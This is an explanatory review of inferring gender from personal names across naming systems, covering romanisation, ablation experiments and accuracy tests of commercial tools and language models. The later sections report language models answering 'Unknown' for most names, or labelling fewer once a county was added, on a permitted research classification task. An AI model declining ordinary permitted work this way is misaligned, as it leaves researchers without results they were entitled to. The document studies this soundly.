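| Russian | Yeltsin, Tolstoy | Yeltsina, Tolstaya | Shevchenko, Chernykh |
| Polish | Kowalski | Kowalska | Nowak |
| Czech | Novák | Nováková | Martinů |
| Greek | Papadopoulos | Papadopoulou | Papandreou |
| Lithuanian | Kazlauskas | Kazlauskienė, Kazlauskaitė or Kazlauskė | some foreign surnames |
| Icelandic | Gunnarsson | Gunnarsdóttir | family names such as Haarde |
| Sikh | Singh | Kaur | Singh as a fixed family name |

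The Russian patronymic also differs by gender (Ivan's son is Ivanovich and his daughter Ivanovna), which helps when the surname has the same form for men and women. Someone called A. I. Shevchenko could be a man or a woman, but the full patronymic would show which.

Traditional Lithuanian surnames show a woman's marital status as well as her gender. The wife of a man named Kazlauskas is Kazlauskienė, and his unmarried daughter is Kazlauskaitė. Since 2003, women have been able to choose a shorter form, Kazlauskė, which shows their gender but not their marital status.

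In Sikh names, most of the gender signal is outside the given name. Given names such as Harpreet and Gurpreet suit either sex, and the name Singh then marks a man and Kaur a woman. Kaur is more reliable than Singh, because many Hindu families and some Sikh families abroad use Singh as an ordinary surname that daughters inherit. Other Sikhs use Singh or Kaur as a middle name before a family surname, where a tool that reads only the first and last words will miss it.

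A name's ending can stop marking gender when a patronymic becomes a family name. Gautam and colleagues note that patronymic naming was popular in Sweden until the nineteenth century and continues in Iceland. A Swedish woman today can be called Samuelsson, although the name once meant "Samuel's son", so *-son* is no evidence of gender in Sweden. In Iceland, it is still strong evidence that the person is a man.

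Migration can also make surname endings unreliable. If a Czech couple called Novák and Nováková settle in a country whose registrars expect one spelling per family, their daughter may be registered as Novák, or their son as Nováková. Inferring gender from the Czech ending would then give the wrong answer for that child.

Recent laws have changed several of these systems. Since 2022, any Czech woman has been able to register the masculine form of her surname without giving a special reason. Iceland's Gender Autonomy Act of 2019 let people with a neutral gender registration use the ending *-bur* in place of *-son* or *-dóttir*, and opened all given names to people of any gender. Germany, by contrast, has since May 2025 allowed gendered forms of a surname for members of the Sorbian minority and for families whose names come from a tradition that uses them.

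The Czech surname Nováková is still very strong evidence that a person is a woman, but Novák is weaker evidence that a person is a man than it used to be, because some women now choose it. It will become weaker still if more women do.

### What romanisation removes

Romanisation preserves, at best, the sound of a name. Names that mark gender by meaning therefore lose the most. Three Chinese names with the surname 张 illustrate how this happens:

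| Characters | Meaning of the given name | Usual association | Pinyin with tones | Pinyin without tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 张伟 | "great" | man | Zhāng Wěi | Zhang Wei |
| 张薇 | a plant, as in the word for "rose" | woman | Zhāng Wēi | Zhang Wei |
| 张威 | "might" | man | Zhāng Wēi | Zhang Wei |

A reader of Chinese recognises the meaning of a name from its characters. Pinyin records only the pronunciation, so 薇 and 威 become identical. The tone mark distinguishes 伟 from both, but passports, journals and most databases omit it, so 张薇, 张威 and 张伟 all become Zhang Wei. The surname doesn't indicate gender, because men and women share the same surnames.

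Many different Chinese given names become identical when written in Pinyin. The 58 million records that Du and Zhang used from Guangdong province contain 560,706 different given names in characters but only 65,971 in Pinyin, an average of 8.5 names per spelling.

They also measured how much signal is lost when names are written in Pinyin. On a test set of 9,800 names, the best model that saw the characters was 81.5% accurate, while their own Pinyin model was 71.7% accurate. In a smaller experiment, converting each Pinyin name into its most probable characters before classifying it gave 68.3% accuracy, lower than the 71% to 73% achieved by models trained directly on Pinyin.

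Even the model with access to the characters got nearly one name in five wrong, so romanisation is not the only difficulty. *For the Underrepresented in Gender Bias Research* (Pan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) points out that some gender information lies in the components of a character and in the combination of two characters. Simple tools that score each character separately and multiply the results miss this information.

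Japanese names keep more of the gender signal when written in Latin letters. Pham and Nguyen list 美 ("beauty") and 子 ("child") among the most common characters in women's names, and 雄 ("man") in men's. The character 子 is usually pronounced *ko* at the end of a name, so Satoko still looks like a woman's name in Latin letters. This explains how Malmasi and Dras could classify Japanese names so well from their spelling even though Ackermann and Zimmer found no useful difference in the final sound. Satoko and the man's name Kazuo both end in "o", but the letters before it distinguish them.

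When different Japanese names become identical in Latin letters, gender is harder to infer only if the names differ in gender. Pham and Nguyen's examples include 由花 and 悠果, two women's names that both become Yuka. But a name like Hiromi could be 裕美, usually a woman's name, or 弘己, usually a man's.

Persian and Russian names have the opposite problem, because one name can be romanised in several ways. Bijary, Ebadpour and Tajbakhsh (2025), in *Agentic Username Suggestion and Multimodal Gender Detection in Online Platforms*, explain that Persian has no standard romanisation and Russian has several competing ones. Yeltsina can also appear as Eltsina or Jelzina. All three spellings keep the feminine ending, so a person who knows the rule can still infer the gender. A lookup table may contain only one spelling and return no label for the others, or it may split its records among them. More data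 can fix this, but it can't show whether a particular Zhang Wei is a man or a woman.

The table below rates how much each part of a name reveals about gender on its own. A part rated "strong" identifies the gender of roughly 90% or more of the people who have it, one rated "weak" only shifts the odds, and one rated "absent" is almost equally common among men and women. The ratings for Vietnamese, Chinese and Japanese names are based on measured accuracy. Those for Russian, Czech, Lithuanian, Icelandic and Sikh names are less certain because they are based mostly on naming rules.

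| Naming system | Given name | Middle name or patronymic | Surname |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | strong | weak overall; strong if a second given name | absent |
| Russian | strong | strong | strong, except invariable surnames |
| Czech | strong | not usual | strong for *-ová*, weaker for its absence |
| Lithuanian | strong | not usual | strong |
| Icelandic | strong | strong (the patronymic comes last) | absent in the few family names |
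| Sikh | weak | strong if Singh or Kaur | strong for Kaur, weaker for Singh |
| Vietnamese | weak | strong | absent |
| Chinese, in characters | weak (about 82% accuracy) | not usual | absent |
| Chinese, in Pinyin | weak (about 72% accuracy) | not usual | absent |
| Japanese, in characters | strong | not usual | absent |
| Japanese, romanised | strong for endings such as *-ko*, weak for names such as Hiromi | not usual | absent |

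## Experiments that remove one part of the name

Naming rules suggest that a Vietnamese middle name matters more than a surname, but they do not show how many more people a tool would mislabel without it. Researchers can measure this with an ablation, in which they train a model on full names, train it again without one part, and compare how accurately the two versions label people outside the training data. Most of the gender experiments below date from 2015 to 2023, so the models are old, though the naming customs have changed much less.

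### How a model learns from letters

A lookup table is no help with a name it doesn't contain. A character model can still label that name, because it has learned which letter sequences are common in men's and women's names. Hu and colleagues built a simple one from the given names of Yahoo users. Their program cuts each name into all its sequences of one to seven letters, so Julia yields *j*, *ul*, *lia* and so on. Each sequence gets a value, which is higher if few other names contain it. The program then compares the sequence's average value in men's names with its average value in women's names:

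$$r_j=\log\frac{\left(1+\sum_{i\in M}x_{ij}\right)/\,(1+n_M)}{\left(1+\sum_{i\in F}x_{ij}\right)/\,(1+n_F)}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the value of sequence $j$ in name $i$, or zero if the name lacks it. $M$ is the set of names held mostly by men, $F$ is the set of all other names, and $n_M$ and $n_F$ are their sizes. The log ratio $r_j$ is positive for a masculine sequence and negative for a feminine one. The added 1s keep $r_j$ finite when a sequence occurs in only one of the sets.

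This invented example shows why it helps to mark where a name ends. Suppose there are 1,000 men's names and 1,000 women's names, and $x$ is 1 when a sequence is present. If "ia" occurs anywhere in 39 of the men's names (Brian, Christian) and 119 of the women's, its log ratio is $\ln(40/120)$, or about −1.1. If only 4 of the men's names end in "ia", against 99 of the women's, the log ratio for the ending is $\ln(5/100)$, or about −3.0. The ending is much better evidence, but a program given only "ia" can't tell Julia from Brian. Hu and colleagues therefore put an underscore at each end of every name, so that Julia contains "ia_" and Brian doesn't. This raised the model's ranking score, on which guessing scores 0.5, by 1% to 3%.

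In the last step, the model learns a weight $w_j$ for each sequence, adds everything up and converts the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{man})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},\qquad s=b+\sum_j w_j\,r_j\,x_{ij}$$

The constant $b$ is the total before any letters are counted. For Anna the total is −9.01, which gives a probability of about 1 in 8,000 that the name belongs to a man.

Hu and colleagues warn against judging the importance of each sequence directly from its weight. In their model, "anna_" counts slightly towards "man" (+0.36) because the shorter "nna_" already counts heavily towards "woman" (−1.19). The sequences overlap, so the model can split the weight among them in odd ways. Removing a whole part of the name and retraining the model is a safer test.

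More complex models read the letters in order. An LSTM, a type of neural network, updates a running summary after each letter and guesses the gender from the final summary. On the Yahoo names, the LSTM did no better than the simple model that adds up letter sequences. It was right for 87.1% of users, compared with 87.6% for the simple model. *Predicting Gender by First Name Using Character-level Machine Learning* (Rego, Silva and Fernandes, 2021) reports a much larger gap on Brazilian given names, where a two-directional LSTM reached 97.0% and a simple additive model 88.9%. This is probably because their additive model used only single letters, while the one at Yahoo used sequences.

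Including very rare names in the training data improved accuracy. About 72% of the distinct given names in the Yahoo data appeared only once. When Hu and colleagues trained only on names with at least 100 users, accuracy on US birth records fell from 96.3% to 88.0%. A single record is weak evidence about any one name, but the model learns a lot about spelling from the rare names together.

### Seven versions of a Vietnamese name

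To and colleagues ran the most complete ablation, testing every combination of surname, middle name and given name. They trained on 70% of their 26,850 names and kept 20% for testing. They used three models: a support vector machine and naive Bayes, which both ignore the order of the words in a name, and an LSTM.

They scored the models by macro F1. For each gender, precision is the share of people given that label who have that gender, and recall is the share of people of that gender who receive the label. The two combine into

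$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

and macro F1 is the plain average of the scores for men and women. Even a useless rule scores well above zero. Men make up 57.7% of the data, so calling everyone male gives a precision of 0.577 and a recall of 1 for men, which is an F1 of 73.2 on a scale of 100. The F1 for women is 0, and the average is 36.6.

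| Parts of the name used | Support vector machine | Naive Bayes | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (everyone labelled male) | 36.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| Surname | 39.6 | 39.2 | 38.2 |
| Given name | 87.0 | 86.9 | 80.0 |
| Middle name | 91.4 | 90.9 | 89.6 |
| Surname + given name | 87.5 | 87.2 | 84.9 |
| Surname + middle name | 91.0 | 90.3 | 89.8 |
| Middle name + given name | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.9 |
| All three | 94.6 | 94.9 | 95.1 |

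(The article's running text gives 92.07 for the LSTM with the middle name alone. The 89.6 here is the one that agrees with its separate scores for men and women.)

Predicting gender from the surname alone is barely better than calling everyone male. Adding the surname to the other two parts of the name lowered the scores of all three models by 0.4 to 0.8 points. A model that learns from about 19,000 names can pick up coincidences, such as a surname that happened to belong to more men in the training sample. An ideal classifier wouldn't do worse with the added information, because it could ignore the surname.

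The results of an ablation always depend on the model as well as the name. Adding the surname to the given name raised the LSTM's scores by 4.9 points, but the other two models gained 0.5 points or less. If Vietnamese surnames carried that much information about gender, these simpler models should have benefited too. To and colleagues trained the LSTM for only two passes through the data, so it may not have learned the given names properly.

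Removing the middle name lowers the support vector machine's score by 8.2 points, and removing the given name lowers it by 3.9. Each part alone is more informative than these losses suggest. Compared with calling everyone male, the middle name adds 54.8 points and the given name 50.4, but together they add only 58.7. Most names therefore carry the same information about gender in both parts. The remaining errors tend to involve words that both sexes use, or a middle name more typical of the other sex. One of the models' common mistakes was to label a woman called Minh Ngọc as a man, and Minh is among the most frequent middle names for men.

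Using the full name also improves gender prediction for Indonesian names, although the gain is smaller. *Predicting the gender of Indonesian names* (Septiandri, 2017) reports that an LSTM reached 90.65% accuracy on first names alone and 92.25% on full names, which removes about one error in six. Most Indonesians don't use a family surname, so the additional words are often other given names.

### Russian names, where the clues repeat

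Russian surnames usually change with gender, so they should indicate it far better than Vietnamese surnames do. Panchenko (2015), in *Text Analysis of Social Networks*, describes a study with Andrey Teterin of 100,000 full names from Facebook. They looked for endings that separate men from women with an error below 5%, and found one in 72% of given names and 68% of surnames. Among the most common surname endings, only 0.21% of people with *-ov* were women, and only 0.28% of those with *-va* were men. Some given-name endings were less reliable, such as *-an* (as in Ivan), which had an error of 4.99%.

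If the two parts were independent, about 91% of people would have an ending that indicates gender in at least one of them. The true figure is probably lower, because someone with a foreign given name is likely to have a foreign surname too.

Panchenko and Teterin removed types of evidence while keeping both parts of the name, so they didn't compare given names with full names. A classifier that used only four feminine endings was right for 85.0% of people. One that used common three-letter sequences reached 94.4%, and one that used a dictionary of given names and surnames reached 95.6%. Combining all three types of evidence gave 95.7%.

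The endings and letter sequences are nearly sufficient on their own, and so is the dictionary. Yet removing the endings and letter sequences from the full classifier lowers its score by only 0.1 points, and removing the dictionary lowers it by 1.1. Someone who ran only those two ablations might conclude that neither kind of evidence matters much. But a small loss shows only that the classifier could do without that evidence given everything else it had, not that the evidence is weak.

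For some people, neither the first name nor the surname indicates gender. Sasha Sidorenko could be a man or a woman, because Sasha is short for both Alexander and Alexandra and surnames in *-enko* don't change with gender. The classifier mislabelled two women, Jenya Chekulenko and Jenya Sergienko, whose names are ambiguous in the same way.

### Thirteen million Yahoo users

Hu and colleagues ran the largest test of what a surname adds, using the full names and declared genders of 13 million Yahoo users from many countries. An LSTM that read only the given name was right for 88.9% of test users. Adding a second LSTM for the surname raised this to 90.1%, a gain they report as 1.1 percentage points, calculated before rounding. With a quite different method, which represents each name by the names it appears alongside in people's email contacts, the surname added 0.8 points. In a separate experiment,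 combining the given name with a record of what users had read and clicked on added 1.2 points, about as much as the surname did.

The overall gain is small because most given names are already enough to infer gender, so the ten-point gain for names shared evenly by women and men applies to few people. Adding the surname helped even more for 54 famous people called Toni (19 women and 35 men), whom the researchers had kept out of the training data, raising accuracy from 55.6% to 85.0%.

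The surname helped only when the model could combine it with the given name. Hu and colleagues' additive model did worse with full names than with given names alone. It assigns each piece of a name a fixed weight and adds the weights up. The weight for a surname such as Rossi should be near zero, so the model can't capture the fact that Rossi makes *Andrea* more likely to be a man. To do that, it would need a separate weight for every pairing of a given-name piece with a surname piece, which would mean 10 billion weights if there were 100,000 pieces of each kind. The model with two LSTMs avoids this by turning each name into 300 numbers and passing all 600 through further layers, where they can affect one another.

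Some of the gain may come from gendered surname endings rather than from nationality. For example, the full-name model correctly labelled Andrea Hlaváčková and Andrea Růžičková, whose surnames end in the feminine *-ová*, as women. A model can learn that ending directly, without identifying the name as Czech or Slovak. Removing the whole surname removes both cues, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

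The labels also limit how accurate a model can be. About 2.3% of the Johns in the Yahoo data were recorded as women. Hu and colleagues treat such cases as noise, although some of those records may be accurate. Either way, a model that classifies every John as a man will be scored as wrong for these users.

### Replacing the surname with a country

If a surname helps mainly by showing which country's naming customs apply, a tool could infer the country from the full name and then look up the given name in that country's data. In *An Open-Source Cultural Consensus Approach to Name-Based Gender Classification*, Van Buskirk and colleagues tried this on names whose gender depends on the country. They used the program Ethnea to guess each person's ethnicity from the given name and surname, matched that ethnicity to one or more countries, and counted only records from those countries.

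Accuracy on these names did not change significantly for the academic authors or the US academics, and it fell significantly for the language-technology researchers. Using gender predictions from Genni, Ethnea's companion program, instead gave better results for the US academics, worse results for the language-technology researchers, and no significant change for the academic authors.

This result is compatible with the Yahoo experiment. The inferred country changed only 12% of the labels on these names, or the labels of roughly 180 people across all three samples. Even if every change had been correct, overall accuracy would have risen by only about 0.8 points. Hu and colleagues had about 2.6 million people in their test set, enough to detect a small average gain and to see that it was concentrated among shared names.

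The methods also use the surname differently. Hu and colleagues' model learned directly from examples which surnames go with male and female Andreas. Van Buskirk and colleagues reduced each surname to an ethnicity and then to a country, which discards endings such as *-ová* and adds a chance of error at each step. Even when the ethnicity is right, the country can be wrong for inferring gender, as with Andrea Fioroni, the Argentine hockey player with an Italian surname. The evidence therefore supports giving the surname to a model that can learn from it, but gives little support for converting it into a country first.

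Even specifying the correct country can reduce the number of correct labels. When Pipal and colleagues specified China as the country for their 10,000 romanised Chinese names, Genderize labelled only 50.0% of them, down from 79.3%, because it had fewer records to draw on. The share of its labels that matched the majority gender rose from 70.4% to 73.7%, but the number of correct labels fell from about 5,580 to about 3,690. Researchers have also added birth year to the given name. In *Beyond Binary Gender Labels*, this improved the accuracy of smaller language models trained for the task, but its effect on large language models varied by model.

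### Olympic athletes

Alexopoulos, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Inference*, tested ready-made tools, whose developers had already decided how to handle surnames. They used the names of 134,732 athletes who competed in the Olympics between 1896 and 2016, about three-quarters of them men. The table gives the F1 scores for women, for whom the differences were generally larger.

| Tool | Given name | Given name + surname | Given name + country | All three |
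|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genderize | 92.1 | not accepted | 91.5 | not accepted |
| Gender-API | 91.0 | 89.4 | 93.0 | 91.8 |
| NamSor | 91.5 | 91.7 | 92.5 | 92.8 |
| ChatGPT (2023) | 91.3 | 93.5 | 94.6 | 95.6 |

Gender-API, a commercial lookup service, did worse when the surname was included. Alexopoulos and colleagues attribute this to parsing, since the tool sometimes treated the given name as the surname. The loss is not evidence of how informative the athletes' surnames were.

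Including the surname raised ChatGPT's score by 2.2 points without the country and by 0.9 points with it, which is consistent with surnames helping partly by indicating where someone comes from. Including the country helped more than including the surname.

NamSor's small average gain combines opposite effects. Including the surname raised its score by 2.2 points for women from China, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Japan, but lowered it by 1.7 points for women from the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia. This may be because an East Asian surname helps the tool interpret a short romanised given name, whereas in countries with many immigrants a surname often points to the customs of an ancestor's country.

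ChatGPT may also have gained from the surname because a full name can identify a particular athlete, whose gender it may have learned from sports reports. Alexopoulos and colleagues compared medallists with other athletes to check whether fame mattered, and every tool generally did better on medallists. But the surname helped ChatGPT about equally in both groups, by 2.0 points for female medallists and 2.2 for other female athletes. If recognition of famous people were the main reason, the gain should have been larger for medallists. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the names came from a public sports website that covered all the athletes, and ChatGPT's training text may have included it. Deleting the surname removes clues to both origin and identity, so the ablation can't separate their effects.

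### When a fuller name produces fewer labels

Language models complicate these experiments because they can decline to answer. Alexopoulos and colleagues got the results above by asking ChatGPT whether to look for a man or a woman when picking up a named person. They had first tried a prompt that described the task as research on discrimination and allowed "Unknown" as an answer. In response to that prompt, ChatGPT answered "Unknown" for about 69,600 athletes when given only their first names, and for about 111,500, or 83% of the athletes, when the surname was added.

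A more recent ablation by Pipal and colleagues found that extra information can have either effect. They removed parts of the names of 2,000 North Carolina voters and asked two language models for each voter's race, which they could check against the voter's own answer:

| Input | Gemini 2.5 Flash: labelled | Gemini 2.5 Flash: correct if labelled | Claude Haiku 4.5: labelled | Claude Haiku 4.5: correct if labelled |
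|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given name | 56.7% | 70.2% | 9.9% | 96.0% |
| Surname | 70.3% | 79.4% | 28.8% | 92.9% |
| Full name | 91.7% | 79.7% | 53.8% | 89.7% |
| Full name + county | 93.1% | 81.0% | 31.1% | 94.1% |

For race, the surname is more useful than the given name, while the reverse is usually true for gender. Adding the voter's county made Gemini slightly more accurate but cut the share of voters that Claude Haiku labelled from 53.8% to 31.1%. Pipal and colleagues suggest that the county made the request look more like a question about an identifiable person, which safety training may lead the model to refuse.

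Accuracy among labelled people can therefore be higher for an input that produces fewer correct labels overall. Claude Haiku reached its highest accuracy among the voters it labelled, 96.0%, with the given name alone. But it labelled so few voters from that input that it was right about only 9.5% of the whole sample, compared with 48.3% when it had the full name.

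## Tests of inference tools on names from around the world

Marathon results are useful for testing gender inference because the runners report their own gender and come from many countries. Sebo, Shamsi and Wang used them in *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, published in April 2026. They took the first 1,000 women and the first 1,000 men to finish each of the 2025 marathons in New York, Berlin, Paris, Shanghai, Tokyo and Dubai. Only 381 women finished in Dubai, so they added 619 from Abu Dhabi. They also dropped one man whose name was missing, which left 11,999 runners from 137 countries, 17% of them Chinese, 16% American and 13% French.

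In January 2026 they submitted the names to three commercial tools. The table shows the results when the tools were not given the runners' nationality. Total error counts a missing label as a mistake.

| Tool | Women labelled as men | Men labelled as women | No label | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NamSor | 5.1% | 4.5% | 0% | 4.8% |
| Genderize | 9.4% | 6.3% | 0.1% | 8.0% |
| Gender API | 12.1% | 4.7% | 0.3% | 8.7% |

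Gender API mislabelled 723 women but only 280 men, so its labels put the share of women among the runners at 46%, when the true share was half. NamSor's errors on women and men nearly cancelled out. Adding each runner's nationality lowered the total error to 7.5% for both Genderize and Gender API, but left NamSor's at 4.8%.

### Errors by nationality

All three tools did far better on European runners than on Asian ones:

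| Runners from | NamSor | Genderize | Gender API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 0.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Asia | 12.8% | 17.3% | 18.6% |
| China | 23.3% | 26.0% | 27.8% |
| Singapore | 30.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% |

The Singapore figures are rough because they may be based on only 20 people. The country-level results include every country with at least 20 runners, and 6, 10 and 8 errors among 20 people would produce exactly these rates. Hong Kong also had among the highest error rates for Genderize (36.5%) and Gender API (40.4%). Ethiopia, at 28.1% for Gender API, was the only country outside Asia in any tool's worst five.

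Chinese runners made up 17% of the sample but accounted for about 83% of NamSor's mistakes, roughly 478 of 577. Without them, its overall error rate falls from 4.8% to 1.0%. The overall rate therefore depends mostly on the share of Chinese runners in the sample, and it is unlikely to hold for a different mix of names.

No tool could have avoided all of the errors on Chinese names, because romanisation had already removed much of the gender signal. Some errors may also come from how Sebo, Shamsi and Wang split the names. The New York, Shanghai and Tokyo results gave each name on a single line. They treated the first word as the given name, and swapped the two parts only when a tool returned no label. If a runner's surname came first, Genderize initially received only the surname, and any label it returned for the surname was probably little better than chance. This may have happened to some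 runners, but it can't have happened to most of those from China and Japan, because Genderize's error rate would then have been close to 50%. It was 26% for China and no more than 19% for Japan.

### Did NamSor win because it had the surname?

Only NamSor received the runners' surnames, because Sebo, Shamsi and Wang wanted each tool to work with its best input. This helps someone choosing a product, but the test can't show whether NamSor has better data or just had more information about each person.

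A surname can indicate whether someone with a name like Andrea is a man or a woman. Santamaría and Mihaljević, in *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services*, found that NamSor classified Andrea Schmidt as female and Andrea Bocelli as male, as expected. In the marathon test, NamSor still led by 2.7 percentage points when the other two tools had the person's nationality but not the surname. Running NamSor on the given names alone would test whether the surname explains its lead.

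Kalhor and Bahrak (2025), in *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, ran a similar test with Persian names. They asked language models to suggest names for imaginary people, removed any surnames, and sent the rest to NamSor and Genderize. In a hand check of 200 names, Genderize was right for 95% and NamSor for 86%. NamSor's first place among the runners therefore doesn't carry over to every set of names, though the reversal could be due to the language or to the missing surnames. The two tools disagreed about 13% of the Persian names but only 3.5% of the English ones.

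### What a confidence threshold costs

Users can reduce wrong labels by keeping only those the tool is confident about. When Sebo, Shamsi and Wang required NamSor to be at least 90% confident, the share of its labels that were wrong fell from 4.8% to 1.1%. But the total error, which also counts missing labels, rose to 21.7% because about a fifth of the runners had no label. These figures imply that the threshold removed about 470 wrong labels and about 2,000 correct ones.

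Dropping every Chinese runner would have worked slightly better than applying the threshold. It would have removed 17% of the runners instead of 21%, and 1.0% of the remaining labels would have been wrong. The threshold disproportionately excluded people from Asian countries, so a researcher who uses one may, in effect, be filtering people by country without realising it.

Whether the threshold is worthwhile depends on how bad a missing label is compared with a wrong one. Santamaría and Mihaljević express this as a weighted error. With $c$ correct labels, $m$ wrong labels and $u$ people without a label, it is

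$$E_w=\frac{m+wu}{c+m+wu}$$

The user chooses the weight $w$. If $w$ is 1, a missing label counts as much as a wrong one, and the formula gives the total error. If $w$ is 0, missing labels don't count. When NamSor labels the marathon runners, the 90% threshold lowers the weighted error only if $w$ is below about 0.15, which means the user must consider a wrong label nearly seven times as bad as a missing one. That weighting is reasonable for a letter that begins "Dear Mr", but less so for a count of women in a profession.

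Thresholds also rely on the tool giving lower confidence scores when it is wrong, which is barely true for Chinese names. Sebo (2022), *How accurate are gender detection tools in predicting the gender for Chinese names?*, found that Gender API's average confidence was 83% for correct labels and 81% for wrong ones. NamSor's averages were 78% and 76%. A threshold would therefore discard correct and wrong labels almost indiscriminately.

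The tools' confidence scores are more useful on Western names. In *Inferring gender from first names*, VanHelene, Khatri and colleagues (2024) tested tools on 32,968 cancer-trial authors, few of whom worked in East Asia. They grouped each tool's labels by stated confidence. Across the groups, average confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.91 for Gender API and 0.82 for Genderize.

### From missing labels to wrong ones

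Missing labels were a much bigger problem when Santamaría and Mihaljević tested five tools on 5,779 academic authors in December 2017. Gender API had the lowest total error, at 7.9%, followed by NamSor at 12.8% and Genderize at 14.3%. The free program gender-guesser left a fifth of the authors unlabelled, but only 2.6% of the labels it gave were wrong, the lowest share of any tool.

In 2017, NamSor's total error for Asian names was 34.6%, but only 9.0% of the labels it gave were wrong. In the marathon test, it labelled every Asian runner, and 12.8% of the labels were wrong. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that NamSor now guesses a gender for many names it once left unlabelled, so its total error could fall even as it misgenders more people.

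The tools performed even worse on Chinese names in Sebo's 2022 study. He drew 20,000 given names in Pinyin from a Chinese database and found total error rates of 53% for NamSor, 65% for Gender API and 90% for Wiki-Gendersort, a free tool based on Wikipedia. NamSor labelled 61% of the women's names as male and 14% of the men's names as female. Sebo concluded that researchers should not use these tools for Chinese names.

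The study's design made the task harder than classifying real people. The database listed each name that both sexes use twice, once as female and once as male, so any label for such a name is wrong for one of its two entries. More than half of the 20,000 entries were such names, so even a perfect tool would have been wrong about roughly 27% of the entries. Sebo also gave rare and common names equal weight, whereas common names dominate a list of runners. The design explains only part of the result, however, because NamSor's total error was still 43% and Gender API's was 66% after he removed the shared names.

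VanHelene and colleagues reran two of the older tests in November 2023 to see whether the tools had improved. On Santamaría and Mihaljević's set of author names, Genderize was right for 92.5% and Gender API for 92.8%. VanHelene and colleagues give the earlier figures as 80% and 87%, but the tables in the 2018 article imply 85.7% and 92.1%. Measured against the figures from the tables, Genderize improved by 6.8 percentage points and Gender API by 0.7.

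Some of the differences in accuracy between tools come from how they handle accents, spaces and hyphens. The other rerun used the names of 6,131 physicians in Switzerland, many of which contain these. Gender API was right for 98.0% and Genderize for 86.2%. The gap was wider for names with accents, at 99.5% against 71.7%. Among the trial authors, Genderize returned no label for given names written as two words, such as Jean Pierre. When the researchers joined the words together, it was right for 76.4% of these names. Users can fix this kind of error before they query the tool.

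High accuracy in a published test may not carry over to a new project. *Do more heads imply better performance?* (2026), a study of scientific teams, used NamSor partly because it had misclassified only about 2% of the Swiss physicians, most of whom came from Western Europe, in an earlier test. When the researchers checked 384 authors from their own data against an existing list of labelled names, NamSor's label matched for only 337, or 87.8%.

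### Labels that come from the names themselves

To score a tool, researchers need to know each person's actual gender. If they guess it from the name, they are only comparing the tool's guess with another guess based on the same evidence.

Suppose annotators label 1,000 people, 600 of them by given name alone. If 2% of these 600 are exceptions, such as a man called Susan, the annotators mislabel 12 people. The tool makes the same 12 mistakes, and the test counts them as correct. The measured error is 1.2 percentage points too low, which matters when the best tools report errors of 2% to 5%.

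Some of the best-known tests have this problem. A third of the labelled authors in Santamaría and Mihaljević's data came from a study of medical journals. In that study, annotators looked at the given name first and searched for the person online only if the name left the gender unclear. Some of VanHelene and colleagues' labels came from an automatic list of typical names such as John and Rebecca.

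Santamaría and Mihaljević also used the tools to check the labels. They rechecked 74 names that every tool had apparently got wrong and changed the recorded gender of 46, which raised every tool's score by about 0.8 percentage points. They relied on pronouns and titles where they could, so most of the changes were probably right. But the check could only raise the tools' scores, because it left alone any wrong label that the tools agreed with.

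The labels can also be missing for the hardest names. VanHelene and colleagues left out trial authors whose gender nobody had yet determined. Of these, 45.6% worked in South Korea, China, Singapore or Taiwan, compared with 3.4% of the authors they kept. The overall accuracies of 96.6% for Genderize and 96.1% for Gender API are therefore what they call a "best-case scenario". Even among the authors they kept, both tools were less than 82% accurate for those four countries.

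*Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) tests a tool called genderComputer in an openly circular way. The researchers asked people to judge the gender of a programming forum's users from their names, then compared those judgments with the tool's. The two agreed for 84% of the names. After the researchers corrected some of the human judgments, agreement rose to 86%, and the share of users judged to be women whom the tool also labelled as women rose from 59% to 83%. The test is a fair measure of how well the tool matches perceived gender, but it can't measure how often the tool misgenders users.

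The marathon test avoids the problem because the runners supplied the labels. It included only people who finished in the women's or men's category, so it doesn't measure errors for non-binary runners.

### Language models as classifiers

Language models are very accurate on clearly gendered names. *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (2025) includes a test of four models on lists of such names, and each labelled 98% to 100% of them correctly.

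Domínguez-Díaz, Goyanes and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative analysis of automatic gender detection from names*, gave two versions of ChatGPT the full names of the 5,779 academic authors and asked for "f" or "m". ChatGPT was right for more than 96%, about three percentage points better than NamSor and Gender API, and left almost nobody unlabelled. But the reference labels were the partly circular ones from 2018, which had been public for years, so some may have been in ChatGPT's training data. ChatGPT also gave no useful measure of confidence, because when the researchers asked for a probability, it nearly always answered 0.99 and occasionally 0.75.

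Pipal and colleagues tested two language models from 2025 on their Pinyin names, allowing them to answer "Unknown". Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only 8.2% of the 10,000 names, and 85.1% of its labels matched the name's majority gender, compared with 70.4% for Genderize. Haiku's rate was higher because the names it labelled were easier. On the 735 names that both tools labelled, each matched the majority gender for 85.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than Genderize on the 2,308 names they both labelled, matching the majority gender for 87.7% compared with 80.9%.

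Haiku labelled as female only 10.4% of the names that mostly belong to women, compared with 61.6% for Genderize. Of the names Haiku labelled female, 91.7% did mostly belong to women, compared with 69.2% for Genderize.

How often a model answers depends heavily on the wording of the request. Pipal and colleagues tried four versions on 200 Chinese names:

| Request | Haiku: labelled | Haiku: correct if labelled | Gemini: labelled | Gemini: correct if labelled |
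|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for the likely gender | 8% | 94% | 26% | 94% |
| With five labelled examples | 49% | 77% | 43% | 92% |
| Described as research on Chinese publishing | 67% | 75% | 62% | 86% |
| Which gender is the name more common for? | 100% | 55% | 81% | 81% |

The wording of the request acts as a confidence threshold that the user can't see or set directly. With the last request, Haiku answered every time but did little better than chance. Gemini correctly labeled about 66% of all the names, up from 24% with the plain request, so the plain request had produced no label for many names that Gemini could get right.

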